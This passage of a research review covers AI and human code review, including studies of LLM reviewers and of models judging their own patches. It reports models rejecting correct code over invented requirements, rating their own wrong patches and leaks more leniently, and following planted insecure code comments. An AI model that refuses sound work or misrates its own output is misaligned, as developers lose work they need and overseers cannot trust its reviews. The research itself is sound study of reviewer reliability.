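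The researchers also varied the models' effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. At each setting it rejected two of the 35 correct changes. It typically ran one test at low effort and two at medium or high. Because its reasoning also increased with effort, the experiment cannot separate the effect of testing from that of reasoning. Separating them would require giving the same model the same repository with and without permission to run code.

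The 45% acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as a wrong change. A model that examined the failed tests judged that the written issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 cases, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of those six. In other cases, the stricter test may have demanded something that nobody had asked for. The three models together accepted wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the written feedback described the defect that made the change wrong, but the reviewer did not treat it as a reason to reject, so a team that reads only the verdict would miss it.

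Shen and colleagues also checked whether Opus remembered the official repairs. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced 67% of the repair's changed lines that did not appear in that text. Opus accepted 71% of wrong changes in reviews where it drew on its memory of the repair, and 46% in the others. The remembered issues may have been harder, or Opus may have accepted changes because they resembled the repair it knew. Memory of public code therefore does not necessarily inflate a reviewer's score.

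### Correct code that reviewers reject

A reviewer can also fail by finding fault with correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, call this overcorrection. They paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of over 700 small programming tasks from three public collections. A model received the written requirement and one of the two solutions, and had to say whether the code met the requirement without running anything.

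The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second for a verdict followed by a short explanation, and the third for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
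|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct code when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked only for a verdict. The effect was largest for GPT-4o. With the verdict-only prompt, it caught 96.3% of the buggy programs and wrongly rejected about 36% of the correct ones, which gives a discrimination score (recall minus the false-alarm rate) of 0.60. With the longer prompt, it caught all the buggy programs but wrongly rejected about 74% of the correct ones, so its discrimination fell to 0.26.

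Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of them, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14.1% they invented a requirement, in 13.2% they claimed a boundary mistake, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% they misread the specification. They rarely cited style or speed. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a short description can have several valid readings and the official solution follows only one.

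The stated reasons don't explain why the longer prompts made things worse. One plausible cause is that the third prompt requires extra work only after a "no", which may suggest that the code probably has a fault. Another is that both longer prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot inform it.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested whether models judge code more accurately when they give their reason before their verdict. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy in each pair, without running them. For three models that often rejected correct designs, Mahmud separately varied whether the reason came before the verdict and whether the prompt told the model to trace the logic step by step. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling the model to trace the logic did not help when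 the verdict still came first, but the two changes together raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. In 15 responses to the original prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion.

Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help, because the answers were nearly always identical and a model that invents a requirement once will usually invent it again.

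The models that Jin and Chen tested are now old, and some newer ones have largely overcome the problem, at least on Mahmud's task. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of the correct designs, while GPT-5.4 still rejected 28.9% and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The bugs may have been fairly easy to spot, since most came from programs that were written by older models and had failed their tests.

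The changes in Shen and colleagues' study had all passed their original tests, so the obvious bugs were already gone. The prompt also told reviewers to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Under those conditions, the models mostly erred by accepting changes they should have rejected. An earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of eight older models, accepted half of the wrong programs it judged. Whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections are more common evidently depends on the model, the instructions and what has happened to the code before review.

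### How many reports are false

Even a reviewer that rarely rejects correct code can produce many false alarms when most of the code is correct. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six of the agent-written Django changes that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 1,000 such changes would include 167 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 at medium effort would reject about 88 of those, along with about 48 of the 833 correct changes, or just under 6%. Its precision would therefore be 65% (88 of 136 rejections). The 6% rate is based on only two rejections of correct changes, so the true precision could be quite different.

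Precision also depends on who decides whether a report is false. Across all three models and effort settings, Shen and colleagues counted 27 rejections of correct changes. In 18 of them, the reviewer had pointed to a real defect that was also present in the official repair. Such a report is a false alarm for deciding whether to accept the change, but the project's developers might still want to know about the defect.

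The problem is worse for comments on a whole pull request. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same comments written by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 78.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 41.7%. Three human experts also disagreed often when they labelled 60 comments from another reviewer, with any two giving the same label between 48% and 75% of the time. A claim that 90% of an AI reviewer's comments are useful therefore means little unless we know who judged them.

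An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. On average, the judges considered 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

Jin and Chen also tried running the code to check whether an alarm was false. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions on a set of tests. They changed the verdict to an acceptance if both versions passed and behaved the same way, which meant the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passed and the fix failed. On MBPP, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 69.0% to 28.9%, with only a small increase in accepted bugs.

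A development team would probably see a smaller improvement, because Jin and Chen used the benchmark's own tests, which amount to an answer key. A team's code has often passed the project's tests before it reaches the reviewer, so running them again adds little. A reviewer would do better to write a new test that fails if its complaint is right. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews included either a concrete input and its output or a command and its result, which may partly explain why the reviewers rejected so little correct code.

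### What developers do with AI comments

Figures from everyday use mostly measure how developers respond. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit's AI reviewer and the developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. CodeRabbit commented more on functional problems than on evolvability, whereas human reviewers usually do the reverse, but its reviews were more likely to be invalid.

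Companies report widely varying results for their own tools:

- Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines, has an estimated resolution rate of nearly 40%, according to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026).
- At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, a figure that *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites.
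- The developers of a security reviewer report in *iCodeReviewer* (2025) that engineers on one production line accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. The trial lasted one week, and acceptance on a second production line was low.

These numbers can't be used to rank the tools, because they measure different things. A comment about a written guideline is easier to check than a claim about a subtle bug. "Resolved" may mean only that someone closed the discussion. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* distinguishes closing a thread and applying a suggested edit from fixing the problem. A developer might also accept a harmless suggestion because that takes less time than disputing it.

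Acceptance partly reflects how easy a comment is to act on. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 22,000 AI comments, which found that comments with a concrete code suggestion were significantly more likely to lead to a change. A company that judges its AI reviewer by acceptance could therefore favour small, ready-made edits over warnings about serious defects that would take days to investigate.

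## How knowing the code and its author changes human review

A reviewer may be familiar with the code, from having written or reviewed earlier versions of the same files, or with the person who wrote the change. Usually the reviewer knows both, because people who work on the same files often review each other's changes. This makes the effects of the two kinds of familiarity easy to confuse.

Knowing the code and knowing its author may well affect review differently. Knowing the code should help a reviewer recognize a defect. Knowing the author might help too, if the reviewer has learned which mistakes that person tends to make, but it might also lead the reviewer to trust the change and read it less carefully. A team can give an AI reviewer either kind of information without the other, so it matters which kind improves human review.

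### Knowing the code

Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, studied expertise in two large open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and OpenStack, a platform for cloud computing. For each module (a directory of source files), they calculated how much of the recent work each developer had done, both as a writer and as a reviewer:

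share of writing = changes the developer wrote / all changes to the module

share of reviewing = sum of the developer's portions of each review / all changes to the module

Reviewers of the same change share credit for the review equally. Suppose a module had 40 changes in the six months before a release, and one developer wrote one of them and was one of two reviewers on 20 others. Her share of the writing is 1/40, or 2.5%, and her share of the reviewing is 20 × ½ / 40, or 25%. Thongtanunam and colleagues set the threshold at 5%, so she counts as a minor writer but a major reviewer. Earlier researchers measured only writing and would have treated her as an outsider.

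The researchers kept only modules in which every change had gone through review, then checked whether developers fixed a defect in each one within two months of the release. In all six releases, the modules with such defects had a larger share of contributors who were minor in both roles. After controlling for module size and how much of the code had changed, the researchers still found a statistically significant link in every release except OpenStack's Folsom. In Qt 5.0, this share accounted for 46% of the statistical model's explanatory power. In four of the six releases, modules with a larger share of contributors who wrote little but reviewed a lot tended to have fewer defects.

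These figures are weaker evidence about review than they seem. The people who were minor in both roles include occasional writers, so some of the extra defects may come from developers changing code they did not know. The measure also depends on how many people work on a module. OpenStack's modules had 17 to 32 contributors on average, and if 30 people shared the work equally, each would have done 3.3% of it and all 30 would count as lacking expertise. The number of contributors was so closely correlated with the share who lacked expertise that the researchers left the number out of their model, so the model can't separate the effect of lacking expertise from the effect of having many contributors.

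The statistical model that Paul and colleagues fitted to their Chromium OS data avoids part of this problem, because every change in it contained a security defect. It estimates how the odds of catching the defect varied with the history of the people involved:

| Feature of the review | Odds ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Review ratio: the reviewer's share of the file's earlier reviews | 1.83 | Yes |
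| File ownership: the share of the file's lines that a developer had modified | 1.52 | No |
| Number of reviewers | 1.04 | No |
| Mutual reviews: earlier reviews between this writer and this reviewer | 1.01 | Yes |
| Reviewing experience: the reviewer's earlier reviews across the project | 0.99 | Yes |

An odds ratio above 1 means that reviewers became more likely to catch a defect as the feature increased by one unit. The units differ, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. Review ratio runs from 0, for someone who took part in none of the file's earlier reviews, to 1, for someone who took part in all of them. If the first had an even chance of catching the defect, the second would have a chance of about 65%. Mutual reviews are a count, so the ratio of 1.01 applies to each additional review. If every additional review had the same effect, 70 of them would double the odds, but this estimate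 is very rough because the ratio is rounded to two decimals.

General reviewing experience, by contrast, was associated with slightly lower odds of catching a security flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may become tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing does not teach people to spot security flaws. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues, 2014) provides some support for the last explanation. Files in the Chromium browser were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviews that fixed earlier vulnerabilities.

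Reviewers who know the code also do better in studies that measure the quality of their comments instead of the defects they miss. At Microsoft, the code's writers found only a third of comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the code, although reviewers learned quickly. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, found that Microsoft reviewers made more useful comments on code they had experience with, and that being on the writer's team made no difference. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, cites similar results from over 100,000 reviews in six open-source communities, and from Mozilla.

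### Knowing the writer

In the browser study by Meneely and colleagues, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. This runs counter to Linus's law, the open-source saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow, which they tested using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. They name a lack of familiarity among collaborators as a key risk factor, along with a lack of security experience.

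The result on mutual reviews in Chromium OS also suggests that acquaintance helps. Paul and colleagues think that two people who review each other's code for a long time learn each other's weaknesses, so they know where to look. An open-source developer surveyed for *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices and Associated Benefits* (Bosu, 2015) similarly said that regular partners know each other's strengths and weaknesses and adjust their reviews to suit. If this is right, acquaintance helps because it gives the reviewer another kind of knowledge.

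But two people who often review each other's code probably work on the same part of the program, so a count of their mutual reviews would also measure how well the reviewer knows the surrounding code. The review ratio would not fully correct for this because it covers only one file. In the open-source community OpenDev, the result was the opposite, and comments tended to be less useful when the code's author and the reviewer had reviewed each other's work more often. Perhaps long-standing partners have already told each other most of what they know.

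### Why risky files have more reviewers

The extra vulnerabilities in files with many reviewers do not show that additional reviewers do harm. A vulnerability gets into the program only if someone writes it and the reviewers then miss it:

chance of an escaped defect = chance that the change contains one × chance that the reviewers miss it

Suppose 2% of the changes to an ordinary file contain a vulnerability, and the file's only reviewer misses half of these vulnerabilities. Then 1% of changes add a vulnerability to the file. For a file that handles passwords, 10% of changes might contain a vulnerability, so the team uses three reviewers, who together miss only 30% of them. Then 3% of changes add a vulnerability. The three reviewers caught a larger share of the vulnerabilities, but a researcher who counts vulnerabilities per file would find three times as many in the password file after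 the same number of changes.

Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, found that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release, so busy files may be risky whoever reviews them. The Chromium OS model also fits this explanation. Every change there contained a defect, which removes the first factor from the equation, and the number of reviewers no longer made a significant difference. (It did not significantly help, either.)

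Removing the first factor is not enough, because some defects are harder to catch than others. If a team sends its most difficult changes to its best reviewers, those reviewers may miss more than colleagues who get the easy ones. Some people also choose difficult work for themselves. One Microsoft developer told Bosu that they were more likely to review changes by newcomers and by people with a history of breaking coding standards. This may partly explain why experienced reviewers did slightly worse in Chromium OS. But Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018) found that newcomers' changes in Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt did not go to experienced reviewers.

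### What reputation buys

A good reputation makes review faster. Bosu and Jeffrey Carver compared well-connected "core" developers with everyone else in eight open-source projects. They identified the core, between 5% and 13% of developers, by position in the network of who reviews whom, and assumed that these developers had better reputations. In Qt, the typical core developer waited 25 hours for a review to finish, while other developers waited 72. Across the eight projects, developers outside the core waited between 2 and 19 times as long.

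Core developers also got more of their code accepted. In Qt, the typical acceptance rate was 86% for core developers and 50% for others, and in Chromium OS it was 88% and 56%. Reviewers may have been lenient towards people they respected, or experienced developers may just have written better code.

More direct signs of lighter scrutiny are mixed. Core developers received significantly fewer comments per change in only four of the eight projects, and had significantly fewer reviewers in only one. They also tended to submit smaller changes. In Qt, the typical change was 14 lines with 3.4 comments for core developers, and 27 lines with 4.0 comments for others. That is about 24 comments per 100 lines for core developers and 15 for others. Dividing comments by lines is a crude adjustment, but it reverses the difference in three of the four projects where core developers received significantly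 fewer comments per change.

Bosu also followed the only four Qt developers who joined as newcomers and reached the core during the later part of the study. Their waiting times fell to the core's level after they had submitted 10 to 25 changes. But three of them had over 80% of their first ten changes accepted, before they had much of a reputation. Four people are a very small sample, but their reputation seems to have shortened their waits more than it raised their acceptance rates.

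The effect on acceptance also looks less general in later research. Kovalenko and Bacchelli found that projects merged newcomers' changes 12% to 19% less often, but found no other difference in treatment that held in all three communities. In the 16 open-source projects that *How Developer Coreness Influences the Patch-Review Process* covers, better-connected developers were usually more likely to get feedback and have their changes accepted only where the community systematically sent all new changes to a mailing list for review.

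The clearest evidence that trust reduces scrutiny comes from reviewers' own reports. More than half of the open-source developers in Bosu's survey, and two-thirds of those at Microsoft, said that the author's identity mattered when they decided whether to accept a review request. One said that with a trusted author they could look mainly for careless mistakes and pay less attention to the overall design. Another was "less likely to spend time reviewing" code from people with a record of good contributions. This is a reasonable way to use scarce time, since good authors probably make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who looks less closely may miss a serious one.

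### Reviewing without the writer's name

In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested hiding the code author's name from reviewers at Google. They built a browser extension that removed the name from the review tool and from email, then randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without it. For about two weeks, 300 engineers used the extension and reported on 5,217 reviews, while 95 others reviewed as usual.

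The engineers could often tell who had written the code even when the name was hidden. In ordinary reviews, they correctly identified 77% of the writers, mostly from the part of the code that had changed or the nature of the change. Google also assigns reviewers at random from a large pool to check that code follows good practice in a particular programming language. These reviewers identified only 5% of the writers.

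Anonymity did not significantly change how long people spent reviewing. The median time rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes in the anonymous group, but also from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes in the comparison group, perhaps because everyone knew they were taking part in a study. Changes that developers later had to undo remained about as common in the anonymous group and became very slightly more common in the comparison group.

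These results do not rule out an effect of trust. Suppose hiding the author's name makes reviewers 20% more thorough, but only when they don't know who wrote the code. In ordinary reviews they didn't know in 23% of cases, so average thoroughness would rise by less than 5%. The number of undone changes is also a crude measure of missed defects, since developers can fix a bug without undoing the change that caused it.

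The engineers reported both benefits and drawbacks of not knowing who wrote the code. When asked about the main benefit, 33% of those who answered said their reviews were more thorough because they could not rely on the writer's expertise. One admitted to being more willing to approve changes from trusted colleagues, even without fully understanding them. But 36% saw no benefit or were unsure. The most common complaint, from 48% of those who described a drawback, was a loss of context, such as why someone had made the change or how urgent it was.

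Engineers used the extension's button for revealing the writer in only about 1% of reviews. Some needed the name to judge whether the writer had permission. In one case, the writer had added a name to the list of people who control a piece of code, and the extension had hidden whose name it was, so the reviewer had to check who the writer was as part of the review.

An author's identity can also affect reviews in ways unrelated to reliability. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that the resistance code authors met at Google varied with all four characteristics in the title. They estimated that this took up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day.

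### Knowledge or trust

Together, the studies offer more evidence that familiarity gives reviewers knowledge than that it gives them trust. Each result on knowledge of the code could have another explanation, but the results mostly agree across different projects and measures. The Chromium OS model is the most useful because it compares reviewers only on changes that contained a defect. Experience with the particular file helped on those changes, but general experience did not.

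Knowing the author has less consistent effects. It was associated with better detection in the two Chromium projects and less useful comments in OpenDev, while at Microsoft there was no difference between teammates and others. Knowing the author may give reviewers both knowledge and trust, whose effects would partly cancel out. Reviewers say they read trusted colleagues' code less closely, which is probably true, but none of these studies shows that they miss more defects as a result.

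Reviewers' beliefs about a change can be linked to a large difference in how often they catch defects. In Chromium OS, the odds of catching a security defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, which Paul and colleagues attribute to extra caution. AI reviewers, by contrast, did worse on bug fixes in the study by Yang and colleagues, so models may not respond to such cues as people do.

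### What to tell an AI reviewer

The human evidence suggests giving an AI reviewer as much relevant knowledge of the code base as possible, without telling it who wrote the change or how sure the writer was. A model that starts each review in a new session is like a person seeing the file for the first time, unless it can look up what earlier reviewers learned. The current code contains only part of that knowledge. Human reviewers benefit from having reviewed the same file before, which suggests that the model should also be able to search past review discussions, earlier bugs in the file and the reasons for unusual design choices. It should probably look these up as needed, since the models in Kumar's experiment did worse when they received a fixed selection of extra context.

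The case for hiding the writer's identity is weaker, but an AI reviewer loses little without it. People use reputation partly to save time, and a model that finishes in minutes has less need to. None of the human studies varied how confident the writer sounded, so the advice to hide the writer's confidence goes beyond their evidence. It assumes that a sentence such as "I have tested this thoroughly and it is safe to merge" would influence a reviewer the way a trusted name does.

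A team that removes the writer's assurances should keep the explanation of the change. The reviewer still needs to know what the code is supposed to do, why someone wants it and which limits it must respect. The team can also give the reviewer the test results, which it can check, instead of the writer's opinion of them. If the change affects permissions, a separate check can confirm that the writer has the right to make it. Knowing a writer is useful because it tells the reviewer which mistakes that writer tends to make, and the instructions could list those mistakes as things to look for without naming the writer.

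Knowing the code and knowing its author should affect a model's reviews differently. Suppose a model reviews the same set of defective and correct changes several times, with or without the project's history, and with each change attributed to a senior engineer, a newcomer or nobody. The history should improve discrimination, the model's ability to tell defective changes from correct ones. The senior engineer's name should mainly make the model less willing to object, which lowers both recall and false alarms. For example, if recall drops from 70% to 55% and false alarms from 20% to 5%, discrimination (recall minus the false-alarm rate) stays at 0.50. An experiment that measured only discrimination would therefore find no effect of the name, even though the model now misses 45% of the defects instead of 30%.

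## How models judge work that is their own

Software teams seldom let people approve their own changes. AI pipelines are often less strict, and many organizations in the LeadDev survey let coding agents review their own code. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* describes Kleene, a review tool at the company GA technologies that runs inside the developer's own coding agent before any human review. If that agent also wrote the change, the model may be checking its own work.

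A model might approve its own faulty code for at least three reasons. Suppose it writes a C function that reads `n` numbers from a file and reserves memory for them with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. If `n` is very large, the multiplication overflows, the program reserves too little memory, and the numbers overwrite adjacent memory. The same model then reviews the function and finds nothing wrong.

- The function may appear in the conversation as something the model has just written, and this may make the model more lenient. The leniency is called self-attribution bias. If a user pasted the same function into a new conversation, the model would object.
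- The model may like the way the function looks, such as its layout, names and comments. If this makes a model choose its own output over another's more often than a neutral judge would, it shows self-preference.
- The model may not know that the function needs a check for overflow, or may never think of it. It would then approve the function in any conversation and any style, whoever had written it.

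An experimenter can separate these by changing one thing at a time: the conversation, the style of the code or the reviewer.

### The same patch in two conversations

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) changed only the conversation. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four sets of tasks. In the first, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue from SWE-bench and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, and the project's tests determined whether the patch was correct. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments, then asked it to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. The other two sets concerned agents that operate a computer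 or handle company email, and might fall for a scam or leak a confidential document.

The researchers had the model rate the same patch in three arrangements, so neither the patch's quality nor its style can explain a difference in the ratings. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" arrangement, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" arrangement, the model wrote the patch and rated it within a single response.

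The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge would score 1, and random ratings would average 0.5. Suppose three correct patches get ratings of 9, 7 and 5, and two wrong ones get 6 and 2. The correct patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a point to every rating would not change AUROC, because the order would stay the same. But raising only the wrong patch's rating of 6 to 8 would lower AUROC to 4/6, or 0.67.

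For patches that GPT-5 wrote and rated, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. This means a wrong patch outranked a correct one in about 1% of pairs in the new conversation, and in 8% and 11% when the patches appeared as GPT-5's own work. The ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct ones. A team could correct for general leniency by raising the score a patch needs for approval, but that wouldn't fix the ranking errors.

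The baseline of 0.99 suggests that most of the wrong patches were easy to recognize. The fall in AUROC might be larger or smaller on subtler defects, such as those Shen and colleagues studied.

The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted bad advice when the patch appeared as its own work. In the email tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had itself leaked the document. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

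### Why labels, reasoning and ordinary tests don't reveal it

Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, which was the model itself, another model or nobody. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. Such labels may matter more in other tasks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that the labels shifted scores for sets of story elements. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models abandoned an answer more often when told that the counterargument was their own.

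Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of a patch did not consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers suggest that where the bias did weaken, the long reasoning may have made the patch seem less like the model's own latest output.

An ordinary test of an AI reviewer could easily miss the problem, because teams usually test reviewers on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 even in the arrangements that presented the patches as Claude's own. A team relying on this result would conclude that the arrangement was safe and then use it to let a model check its own patches. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92.

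This comparison changes the judge as well as the writer, so it alone can't show that ownership matters. But Khullar and colleagues also had many models rate one another's patches, and the ratings rose mainly when a model rated its own. The computer-use tasks were an exception. There, the model rated an action as less risky when it was presented as the model's own, even though the model had not chosen it.

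Other experiments suggest that models often have the knowledge to correct their own errors but fail to use it. By the measure used in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models on average failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside. They made some of the missing corrections when they were forced to continue with a word such as "But" or "However" after the error. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick to it. When it believed the answer came from another model, it changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%).

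This resembles what psychologists call choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it, though the cause may be different. A model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written could be enough to produce the effect, without any intention to conceal mistakes. Such consistency is usually desirable in a conversation.

Khullar and colleagues tested fairly simple tasks, in which the model produced one patch or action and then judged it. They did not study an agent that has worked on the same code for hours and repeatedly described its progress as successful. The bias might be stronger in such an agent because it has endorsed its own work more often, or weaker because the original decision is far back in the conversation.

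### A preference for one's own style

A new conversation no longer shows the model that it just wrote the code, but the code is still in that model's style. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether this style influences judgement. They had five models write solutions to 257 short Python tasks from MBPP. A judge then saw two anonymous solutions to the same task, one of them its own, and chose the better one. They instructed it to consider correctness first and to disregard comments and formatting.

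A model that often chooses its own solution may simply have written the better one. The researchers therefore gave the same pairs, in the same order, to the writer of the other solution and to a neutral model:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chooses its own solution − share in which a neutral judge chooses that solution

The clearest case involved Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how often each judge chose Claude's solution over DeepSeek's, before and after the researchers removed most differences in style.

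| Judge | Original code | Normalized code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (neutral) | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

On the original code, Claude chose its own solution 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini did. Correctness does not explain this, because the gap between Claude and DeepSeek as judges was just as large when both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

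Claude apparently preferred documented code, despite the instruction to disregard comments. It had put a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, in 98% of its MBPP solutions. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when it compared Gemini's code with DeepSeek's, where it had no solution of its own to favour. Against Gemini, whose code is also well documented, Claude showed no significant preference for its own code.

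Barkhordar and Thapa normalized the code with a program that removed docstrings, comments and type annotations, renamed local variables to names such as `v0` and `v1`, and standardized the formatting. The solutions still passed the same tests. Claude then chose its own solutions slightly less often than Gemini chose them. It chose them 4.3 points more often than DeepSeek did, but with only 184 pairs left, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out a large remaining preference, but a small one could still exist.

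In the other pairs, any clear self-preference could be explained by the neutral judge's own tastes. All three judges, including GPT-5, chose GPT-5's code over DeepSeek's about 71% of the time, so GPT-5 was probably just picking the solutions most judges would pick. DeepSeek, whose solutions are short and sparsely documented, preferred the other model's code in every pair.

The models were also bad at recognizing their own work. When a model saw one solution and had to say whether it had written it, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on its own code and on other models' code) was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 always answered no. When asked to pick their own solution out of two, most models chose the longer one. The code still contained traces of its writer that the models failed to use, since a simple classifier trained for the task identified GPT-5's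 normalized code in 93% to 96% of pairs.

If models can hardly tell which code is theirs, it is somewhat puzzling that the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study rose mainly for the models' own patches. Perhaps a model responds to code it would have been likely to write, without being able to report that the code is familiar. Neither study tests this. Barkhordar and Thapa also used mostly small, fast models and very short programs, and stronger models might recognize their own code better.

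Changing the style of other kinds of text also reduces models' preference for their own work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured this preference by comparing each judge's choices with the combined verdict of strong outside models. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in a single style, Llama 3.1 8B's preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

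### Bias or a hard problem

Many measurements of self-preference may reflect the judge's difficulty with the problem rather than a bias toward its own work. Researchers often look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competing answer is right, and they count it as bias if the judge chooses its own. But a judge that got the problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right. It could choose its own answer by guessing, or because of a superficial feature that would have misled it in anyone's work.

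Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a control for this. They keep the problem and the correct answer, and replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judge now has no answer of its own to favour, but the problem is just as hard:

excess self-preference = chance that the judge chooses its own wrong answer − chance that it chooses another model's wrong answer

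On a set of programming tasks called MBPP+, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong solution over a correct one 25.8% of the time. It chose other models' wrong solutions 15.5% of the time, so only 10.3 percentage points depended on whose solution it was. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong solution 29.6% of the time, only one point more often than it chose other models'. Across the 11 models tested, the average rate was about 33% for a model's own wrong solutions, just over four points higher than for other models'.

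Across all 37,448 comparisons, which also covered subjects such as mathematics and translation, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Having the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the remaining bias in some cases and increased it in others.

The control is imperfect because one wrong solution can be more convincing than another. For example, a program that fails on one rare input is harder to reject than one that doesn't run. This is less of a worry because the researchers got similar results when they used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, or only models of similar ability. But the models are old, and seven of the 11 still significantly favoured their own code on MBPP+, so the critique lowers the estimate of self-preference, though not to zero.

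A different control suggests that some models are biased against themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired answers that two strong outside judges had scored as almost equally good. It then compared how often a model chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others and three showed no clear tendency either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them in 19% of such pairs against a baseline of 42%. Only three of the 100 questions involved writing code. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than humans and unrelated judges did. So it would be unwise to assume that a model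 does or does not favour its own answers without testing it on the relevant kind of work.

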